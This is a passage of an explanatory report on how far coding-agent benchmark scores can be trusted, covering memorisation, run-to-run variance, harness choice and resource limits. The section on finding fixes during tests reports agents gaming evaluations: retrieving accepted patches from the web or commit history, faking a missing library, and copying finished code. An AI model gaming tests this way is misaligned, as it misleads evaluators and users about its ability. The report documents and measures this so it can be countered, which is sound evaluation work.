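Publishing the verdicts would also help because few auditors are neutral. OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks. Its February audit is more credible because it criticised a benchmark OpenAI had created. Its July audit criticised another company's benchmark, on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had the best published score. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, the July audit came out on July 8, the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

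Companies that build competing tests have a similar interest. Datacurve hosts DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written software tasks, and would benefit if developers stopped using Pro. Scale AI has the opposite interest, since it made Pro and now offers V2. Academic researchers have a milder interest in finding faults, because a tool for finding them looks better the more it finds.

The findings may still be right, and the Pylint fault is obvious to anyone who reads the test. But an overall percentage deserves less trust than a list of tasks that other people can check. Wang and colleagues released their findings for every task, and both teams that wrote new tests released them.

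## Evidence that models knew or looked up the answers

Even on a task with sound tests, a model can pass without working out the fix, either by remembering it from training data or by finding it during the run. Memory is hard to prove because a remembered patch looks like any other patch and evaluators can't switch the memory off. The evidence about lookups is much stronger because the run's log records them and evaluators can usually block them.

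### OpenAI's recall probe

In February 2026 OpenAI tested how much of SWE-bench Verified it could extract from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model with varying prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much information the reply contained that wasn't in the prompts. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. People reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

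All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions, but some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, Gemini wrote out details of the description and the corrected rule for valid usernames, with the right line numbers. It's hard to see how it could have done that without having seen the task.

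Opus 4.5 named the file and function for an Astropy task and quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix deletes. Those lines were in Astropy before the fix, so Opus may have remembered the project rather than the solution, and an agent would see them anyway when it opened the file. GPT-5.2 produced the right new condition for a Django function, but it had been given a hint that the function shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`, which is nearly the fix itself.

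OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence, or how many points memory adds to any model's score. The questioner could see the answer and had 15 tries, so the probe may have drawn out more than a model uses in a normal run.

One normal run does show how memory could help. The tests for another Django task require an option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option in about version 4.1. A programmer who had read the release notes would know that too, but the information comes from after the point in Django's history where the task is set.

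The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. These results were one reason OpenAI briefly recommended Pro.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models could name the file that needed changing when given only the project's name and the text of an issue, without any code or list of files. An answer counted as correct if it matched any file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76%.

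The abstract compares this with at most 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench, although the paper's own chart goes up to 56%. Other researchers have called these projects "unseen", which is wrong. They include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, and Liang and colleagues chose them because models had probably trained on them. These are o3's results:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | All issues | Issues that don't mention a file path or import |
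|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |

Most of the drop happens within the SWE-bench projects. Accuracy falls by 17 points from Verified to newer issues in the same projects, then by another four on issues from other projects, a difference within the margin of error. If o3 knew the SWE-bench projects well, it should have done nearly as well on their newer issues. So the results fit memory of particular issues better than general familiarity with the projects.

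Factors other than memorized answers could also explain these results. OpenAI's reviewers selected Verified tasks partly for clearly written issues, which make the file easier to guess. Projects also move their files around, so a model's knowledge of the layout goes out of date. Naming a file is only the first step of a repair. Someone who has worked on Django for years could often name the right file from experience too.

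A second test in the same paper gives stronger evidence. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix changes and asked models to rewrite them. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the human-written fixed code (a token is a word or a piece of one). For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Correct code can take many forms, so a large overlap suggests that the model had seen the fixed code.

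*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a much larger gap on the file-naming test, but under a stricter rule that counted an answer only if it included every file the fix changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met this standard for 65% of Verified issues and 12% of issues from five other Python projects. When one correct file was enough, the figures were 73% and 43%. Naming every file is harder when a fix changes several, so the fivefold gap may arise partly because fixes in the other projects change more files.

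### Disguising familiar code

Neither of these studies measured how much models' memory changes the pass rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this by disguising the SWE-bench projects. They reworded the issue and renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, so that Django's class `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. A translation program converted names between the disguised and original versions, and they graded the result with the benchmark's normal tests.

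Three models that attempted all 500 Verified tasks lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaked answers, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself. Rewording the issue didn't change the scores of two of these models and lowered the third's by two points.

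In one Django task, an agent working on the original code went almost straight to the right folder and finished in 37 actions. On the disguised code it took 217 actions, most of them spent navigating, and produced the same patch.

But names also help readers understand code. Even a person who had never memorised a fix would be slower in a version of Django where database queries are called ledgers. To account for this, Chen, Yang and colleagues used 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and the disguise increased the number of actions it needed by only 8%, compared with 76% on Verified.

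The difference in actions is good evidence that familiarity matters. The unchanged pass rate is weaker evidence, because chance could hide a real drop. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks. Even a perfect control would not show whether models remember the fixes or just know Django well, and the passes would be unearned only if models remember the fixes.

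### Task age and solve rates

If models remember older fixes better, leading systems should solve older tasks more often. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked this on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The correlation between the year of the human fix and the share of the top ten systems that solved the task was -0.069 (95% interval -0.148 to +0.012). Systems solved newer tasks slightly less often, as memorisation would predict, but the interval includes zero. A correlation of this size would account for about half a percent of the variation between tasks.

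This result is fair evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but we can learn little from it about contamination overall, because the test compares old tasks with slightly older ones and the models could have seen all of them. Every SWE-bench task existed by October 2023, and the leading systems date from 2025. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 94% of SWE-bench issues predate the training cut-offs of the most common models.

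Age is also a poor measure of exposure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy. A fix from 2021 that people discussed and copied widely may appear in the training data far more often than an obscure one from 2015. Copies of the benchmark itself contain all the tasks, old and new. If older tasks happen to be harder, that could also hide an effect of exposure.

### Finding the fix during the test

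The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are on the public web. In some versions of the benchmark, they were also in the agent's copy of the project, which still contained a record of later changes.

Jain's June 2026 study, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how often agents took advantage of this. It comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public Pro tasks, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the accepted change or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

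Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus passed about 637 tasks with the sources open, and about 401 of those passes (63%) used a retrieved fix. With the sources closed, it passed about 534, a drop of 14 points. If it kept all the passes it had worked out for itself, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had previously looked up the answer, so it hadn't needed most of the lookups.

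*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the revised Pro, reports a similar figure from a separate experiment. A frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds.

Lookups also distort comparisons between models, because some models do it much more than others. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual include these:

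| Model and effort setting | Sources open | Sources closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points when the sources are open but by only six when they are closed, so well over half of the apparent progress between the two models disappears. Among all 18 models and settings, closing the sources moves Composer 2.5 from ninth to last and Opus 4.6 at max effort from fifteenth to eighth.

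Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model had the largest drop on Pro, which makes the study more believable. A more serious problem is that cutting off internet access also removes ordinary help such as documentation, so not every lost pass was due to copying. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, since telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the fix.

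This may be why *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) got a different result from Cursor's for the same model. Removing the stored history alone lowered Opus 4.6's Pro score from 57.45% to 50.58%, whereas Cursor found a drop of less than one point with both sources closed. The agent had opened the fix in the history on only 4.67% of the tasks, so losing every one of those passes wouldn't explain the full 6.9-point drop. Two Qwen models told to inspect the history scored 17 and 21 points higher than they did without it. Readers can't correct an old Pro score for lookups by subtracting a standard number of points.

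*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents by rewarding successful attempts, reports that models also retrieved fixes on SWE-bench Verified and during training. Some copied finished code from other folders on the test machine. Rewarding such attempts in training presumably teaches a model to look for existing fixes more often.

A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug is right to use it. A benchmark score from a model that could look up existing fixes may therefore be decent evidence of how well it does that kind of work, but it is much poorer evidence of how well it would fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

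### Remedies and their costs

Keeping both the tasks and their solutions private, as in the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro, protects against models memorizing the answers or looking them up. But outsiders then can't check the tasks for faulty tests, and they have to trust whoever publishes the scores. The tasks also become less private with use, because testing a company's model over the internet sends them to that company's computers.

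Tasks built from recent issues don't have to be kept secret, because a model can't have memorized a fix written after its training ended. Projects such as SWE-rebench keep collecting new issues for this reason. But each batch is small, like the 110 tasks that Chen, Yang and colleagues used, and batches can differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17% on those tasks and 47% on Verified, but memorization may not explain the whole 30-point gap. The tasks also have to be replaced as newer models come out, which makes long-term trends hard to follow. And a fix is on the web as soon as the project accepts it, so an agent with internet access can still find it.

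Blocking internet access stops models from looking up answers online, if evaluators do it thoroughly. The Center for AI Safety removed the commit history from its Pro tasks and blocked a list of GitHub addresses, but it concedes that stronger models may find other ways to game the test. Epoch AI allows no network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. In Pro V2, the agent can connect only to the model that drives it.

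A few agents in the V2 tests couldn't download a software library, so they built a fake one outside their patch and passed. Dan and colleagues caught these cases by applying each patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading it. They point out that their set-up doesn't prevent memorisation, because the fixes were public before the models they tested existed. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on V2 without looking up answers on the web, but it may have remembered some of them.

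Blocking network access also makes the test less like ordinary work, in which programmers read documentation and look up error messages. It isn't possible for Toolathlon, because some of its tasks need live online services.

The alternative is to leave the internet open and check how each pass came about. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes two versions of this, for two of the benchmarks in its combined coding score:

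- On FrontierCode, whose unreleased tasks come from real open-source projects, a program searches the log for known signs of a lookup. Opening the original fix means an automatic zero. Less clear signs, such as visiting a copy of the project, go to Claude Opus 5.5, which decides whether the pass counts.
- On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the complete log of every passing attempt, along with the task, tests and reference solution. Installing packages and reading documentation are fine, and so is an unsuccessful search for the answer if the agent then works it out. Obtaining the solution from outside is not, even if the agent rewrites it in its own words.

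This keeps the working conditions realistic, but it requires complete logs and a judge that gets borderline cases right. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for either judge. Its Terminal-Bench rules also disqualify a result that the agent "never computed", which could catch a remembered number. A remembered patch is much harder to catch, because an agent solving the problem honestly may also write the patch without looking anything up.

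Giving zero for a lookup also lowers the score much more than preventing it. Opus 4.8 solved 73.0% of Pro without access to the sources, but it would have scored about 32% if Cursor had kept its original attempts and given zero for every retrieved fix.

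## Experiments that rerun the same model

A published score comes from particular runs in one harness on one set of machines. Researchers can measure how much such conditions affect the score by rerunning the same model, first with nothing changed and then with a different harness, more memory or another effort setting.

### Chance between runs and the choice of tasks

A system's score can differ from its true success rate for two unrelated reasons. The system may have had a lucky run, or the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit it. More runs reduce the error from luck but not the error from the choice of tasks.

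To separate the two, give each task i its own chance of success pᵢ, the share of attempts that the system would pass if it tried that task forever. Two quantities then matter:

- **V** is the variance of pᵢ across tasks. It is large when the system nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.
- **W** is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how unpredictable a single attempt is. A task that the system always or never solves adds nothing to W, and one that it solves half the time adds the most.

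For a score averaged over n tasks with k runs of each,

standard error = √( V/n + W/(n × k) )

With one run, this reduces to the formula given earlier, because V and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. More runs shrink the second term towards zero, but no number of runs removes √(V/n). W is easy to calculate from published results because it equals pass@2 minus pass@1.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's Toolathlon result shows how this works. The counts given earlier (22 tasks solved in all three runs, 25 in two, 9 in one and 52 in none) give a pass@2 of 49.1%, against a pass@1 of 38.6%, so W is 0.105. The 108 observed success rates have a variance of 0.169. Part of this (W/3, or 0.035) is leftover chance from having only three runs, which leaves about 0.134 for V. The standard error is then

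√( 0.134/108 + 0.105/324 ) = 0.040

or 4.0 points. The choice of tasks alone contributes 3.5 points and chance between runs 1.8. (Errors combine by adding their squares.) The same V and W show what other designs would achieve:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 4.7 points |
| 108 | 3 | 4.0 points |
| 108 | 10 | 3.7 points |
| 108 | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 324 | 1 | 2.7 points |

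The ±2.7 that Li and colleagues print is the standard deviation of the three run scores, so its match with the last row is a coincidence. It indicates how far the score is likely to move if someone reruns the same 108 tasks once. The formula predicts √(W/108), or 3.1 points, so 2.7 is about as expected. Estimating how the model would do on other office chores of the same kind requires the 4.0 instead, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 46%.

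A spread calculated from only three runs is also very rough. The ±0.8 that Li and colleagues report for o4-mini, far smaller than Claude's spread, is low by chance. In those runs, o4-mini solved 4 tasks all three times and 25 only once or twice, which implies a typical spread of 2.7 points.

### Sixty thousand runs of SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The experiment combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

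Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap exaggerates the typical variation, because the distance between extremes grows with the number of runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If two systems each have one run and a standard deviation of 1.5, chance alone gives their difference a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A three-point lead, which is common in papers that announce an improvement, could then easily come from luck.

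Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of σ and a true improvement of d, each system needs about 15.7 × σ²/d² runs. At σ = 1.5, that is 2 runs for a five-point improvement, 9 for two points and 36 for one point. More runs can only help show whether a system is better on these 500 tasks, not whether it is better on other software.

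The three models scored between 16% and 64%, a range that leaves more room for mixed results than scores near 100% do. At an average of 95%, W cannot exceed 0.0475, which limits the standard deviation between runs to about one point.

In the experiment, runs at temperature 0 varied at least as much as the other runs. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks an unlikely token from its list of candidates. At 0 it should always pick the most likely one, which would make the runs identical. But the computers that run large models handle many requests at once and round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on the load, so two nearly tied candidates can swap places.

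One Django task shows how such a small difference can grow. The task was to add a way to loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator`, the class that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then phrased the next step of their reasoning differently. One run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task. Most pairs of runs diverge within the first 1% of the run, and they rarely converge again because each token depends on the ones before it.

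A model's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary a lot. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. It solved between 52 and 56 tasks in each run, but 98 different tasks across all six. The difference between pass@2 (23.9%) and pass@1 (17.9%) implies a typical spread of 1.4 points between runs. The observed spread was only 0.5, so another six runs would probably agree less closely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, one model scored 0 on a task in one run and 0.679 on the same task in another, although the software started from the same state each time.

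### What pass^k adds

Pass@1 cannot distinguish a system that always solves half the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. Pass^k can. Bjarnason and colleagues report these results:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Dividing pass^5 by pass@1 gives the chance that an agent that has just solved a task would solve it four more times in a row. This chance is 77% for Devstral-2 and 45% for DeepSWE-preview. Devstral-2 is therefore much more likely to repeat a success, though higher-scoring agents tend to do better on this ratio anyway.

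*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether repeatability has kept pace with scores in 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which tests a general assistant with web browsing and files, and 26 of the 50 airline requests in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which another team had found errors. An overall reliability score, which combined several measures of consistency, robustness and self-assessment, improved only slightly over the two years, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

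They measure whether outcomes repeat by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. They found low averages for all models, and smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher.

This measure gives a high score to a model that fails every time. On the 2025 Toolathlon results, it gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.93, although Gemini passed only 3.7% of its attempts. Some of the apparent advantage of small models could come from this. Pass^k avoids the problem because it counts only repeated successes. Rabanser and colleagues also used just one harness per benchmark, and neither benchmark is mainly about programming, so their finding may not apply to coding agents. How much reliability matters also depends on the use. As they point out, someone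 who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten, while an unattended system may do damage.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All four used the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. For most tasks, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with five submitted patches, all wrong |
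|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

The last column is the most relevant to catching errors by running an agent several times and looking for disagreement. GPT-5's five failed patches for a task were far more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, which suggests that it misread the issue in the same way each time. Asking it to explain the bug before editing (46.0%) or to write a failing test first (44.0%) barely changed its pass rate.

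All four models failed eight of the 50 tasks in every run. Mehta sees these tasks as traps, in which the obvious reading of the issue leads away from the real fix. But broken tasks would produce the same pattern, because a sensible patch will fail every time if the test requires a function name that isn't given. A random sample of 50 tasks from Verified would include about eight of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. Repeated failure shows that a result is stable, but finding out whether the task or the patch is wrong requires reading both.

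### Changing the harness

Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment also contains a large harness effect, because they ran every model in both harnesses. These are the results at each model's recommended temperature:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 lost nearly 29 points in the second harness, R2E-Gym, so it is either far ahead of DeepSWE-preview or level with it, depending on the harness. DeepSWE-preview did slightly better in R2E-Gym, where it was trained. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 still solved about 60% of the tasks there at least once in five attempts, so the harness seems to have made it much less reliable without removing most of its ability.

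The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, applied the idea more widely. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. They started the project because existing scores were hard to compare. Earlier evaluations had run four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, on SWE-bench and in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in another.

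The run logs show the causes of some of these effects. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent is supposed to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. One harness instead required it to return an answer in every case and mark it as unsuccessful, so models sometimes submitted an explanation of why they had no answer and lost credit. A harness for τ-bench's airline tasks included benchmark problems among its worked examples, so the researchers had to discard its results.

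A later result on CORE-Bench Hard raised some doubts about HAL's own method. Nicholas Carlini tried the benchmark in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, instead of CORE-Agent, HAL's standard harness for it. The HAL team then published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
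| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* ranking, each of the Claude Code results comes from a single run. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so if chance plays about the same part as on Toolathlon, two runs of the same system would typically differ by about three tasks. The drop for Opus 4.1 could be luck, but the gain of 16 tasks for Opus 4.5 could not. HAL's team doesn't know the cause. Newer Claude models may have learned to work with Claude Code in particular, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models and get in the way of strong ones. (Correcting grading errors then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%.)

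Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is the best source for recent models. Its staff ran the leaderboard entries, which include six models tested both in their developer's product and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's common harness.

| Model | Developer's product | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
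| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Five of the six models scored higher in their developer's product than in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 0.3 points when each runs in its developer's product but trails it by 2.2 in Terminus 2. Both gaps are small, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* includes a later copy of the ranking in which Fable 5 leads in the products too, by 83.8% to 83.2%. The gaps between the two Gemini models are larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads its predecessor by 4.4 points in Google's product but trails it by 4.1 in Terminus 2, so whether the newer model scores higher depends on the harness.

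R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives two more scores for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, 88.0% from OpenAI and about 81% from Anthropic's test of the model in mini-SWE-agent. The four scores are spread over almost ten points.

### The range of 30 points on the SWE-bench leaderboard

Liu and colleagues looked for harness effects in existing results instead of running models. They identified the model and harness behind each of 134 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the records were good enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on the harness, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range for models with at least two harnesses is 15.6 points. By comparison, the leaderboard's top thirty submissions are within 8.8 points of each other.

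Which harness scores higher also depends on the model. Agentless and EPAM's agent, for example, rank in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. Adding a fixed number of points to every score from a weaker harness therefore can't correct for the differences between harnesses.

But the 29.8 points shouldn't be taken as the effect of the harness, because different teams made these submissions at different times, and some put far more work into tuning than others. Only 46% of submissions name a single usable model. In five cases a team submitted the same named combination more than once, and the repeats differ by 13 to 116 solved tasks. EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 198 solved tasks to 314, presumably because EPAM had improved the agent in the meantime. Liu and colleagues say their design doesn't identify causes.

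The controlled comparisons suggest that a current model's score normally differs by a few points between two competent harnesses. The gap can be much larger when a model and a harness are poorly matched, as with Devstral-2 (29 points) and Opus 4.5 (36 points).

### Memory, time limits and effort

Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computer. The company began the study after noticing that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of machine errors. Each task comes with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded them, while the official system allowed brief overruns.

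Anthropic then tried six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all. The score rose by 6 points in total, more than chance would explain. It did so in two stages:

- **Up to three times the recommended resources**, machine errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely moved. Most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
- **Beyond that**, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before.

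In one task the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some agents start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works under a tight or a loose limit. The memory limit therefore affects whether the task favours agents that use few resources or agents that use whatever is available.

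The 6-point difference was on Terminal-Bench. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, each attempted ten times, giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need less of it. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless both systems had matching set-ups. It has also noticed scores varying with the time of day, perhaps because its models respond more slowly when many people use them, but it hasn't measured this properly.

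Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Leading models rarely reach that limit, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers now also state which changes make old scores invalid. Everyone has to rerun a task if its instructions or resources change, but the maintainers can regrade the saved attempts if only the grader changes.

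Changes like these seem to affect the level of the scores more than the order. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes the repair of 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some of which had resource limits too tight for valid solutions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repair had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order. This is reassuring for broad comparisons, though agents next to each other in the ranking could still swap places.

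Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. More effort costs more and doesn't reliably help. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting scored the same or worse in 21 of them. They describe this in the abstract as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong, because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect 18 or slightly more. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that effort hurts, and suggests only that its benefit was too small or too uneven to show up in these tests.

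A more recent comparison suggests that higher effort brings a small benefit at nearly three times the cost. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page covers a benchmark that tracks how code quality declines as an agent keeps adding to a program. Under the strictest rule, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3% of the benchmark's 196 checkpoints at extra-high effort and 14.8% at medium effort, a difference of three checkpoints. The cost per checkpoint was $3.87 at extra-high effort and $1.33 at medium. The two runs also used different versions of OpenAI's Codex software, so effort may not explain the difference in scores.

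Temperature can affect some models' scores much more than others'. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. An evaluator who sets every model to 0 to get repeatable results can therefore put one of them at a large disadvantage and still not get identical runs.

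### A common harness or each developer's own

Some leaderboards, such as SWE-bench's "Bash Only" ranking, run every model in one harness. For the February 2026 results that Willison reported, the SWE-bench team ran all the models itself with the same prompt. The top ten ranged from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 70.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the harness fixed, a difference between two entries must come from the models, their settings or chance, but it can be hard to tell which. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 1.2 points higher than its successor, Opus 4.6, but the ranking labels only the older model "high reasoning", and the gap amounts to six tasks.

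Outsiders can also repeat such a test, whereas companies constantly update their own products. Epoch AI notes on its *Terminal-Bench* page that some of these products choose or adjust the model's effort themselves, and that evaluators can't see or change this. A score from a developer's product may therefore reflect more effort from the model as much as better tools.

One reason to test each model in its developer's own harness is that people buy the two together. A customer who pays for Claude Code learns little from Claude's score in a harness that no customer uses. Developers also increasingly train their models to work with their own tools, so testing in a common harness can badly underestimate what a model can do. With a common harness, HAL would have put Opus 4.5 nine points behind the older Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard, even though Opus 4.5 could solve nearly all of the benchmark. After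 that result, HAL's team began to consider looking for harnesses that suit particular models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* similarly argues that measuring the best that models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code, even though using them makes results harder to reproduce.

A common harness can also favor some models over others, even when it treats them alike. Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview scored equally well in R2E-Gym but 32 points apart in nano-agent, so a benchmark that used only one of these harnesses would have given a different comparison depending on which one it was.

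For someone choosing a product, the most useful scores are those from the products themselves, shown with effort level and cost. A claim that one model is better than another requires the lead to hold in more than one harness, ideally a common one and each developer's own, as on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. This standard is hard to meet for the leading models. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, the top three are Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, and changing the harness has often moved a single model's score by more than the 3.1 points between first and third.

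## Task-by-task analysis: how few tasks decide a ranking

Two systems with the same average score can solve different tasks. The SWE-bench maintainers publish whether each leaderboard submission passed each task, so anyone can compare systems task by task. Liu and colleagues did this for 254 submissions, using results downloaded in July 2026. They found that the leaders on Verified mostly pass and fail the same tasks, so the remaining tasks decide their order. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025 and the best one solves 79.2%, so the findings don't cover later models such as Claude Fable 5.

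### The tasks that separate the leaders

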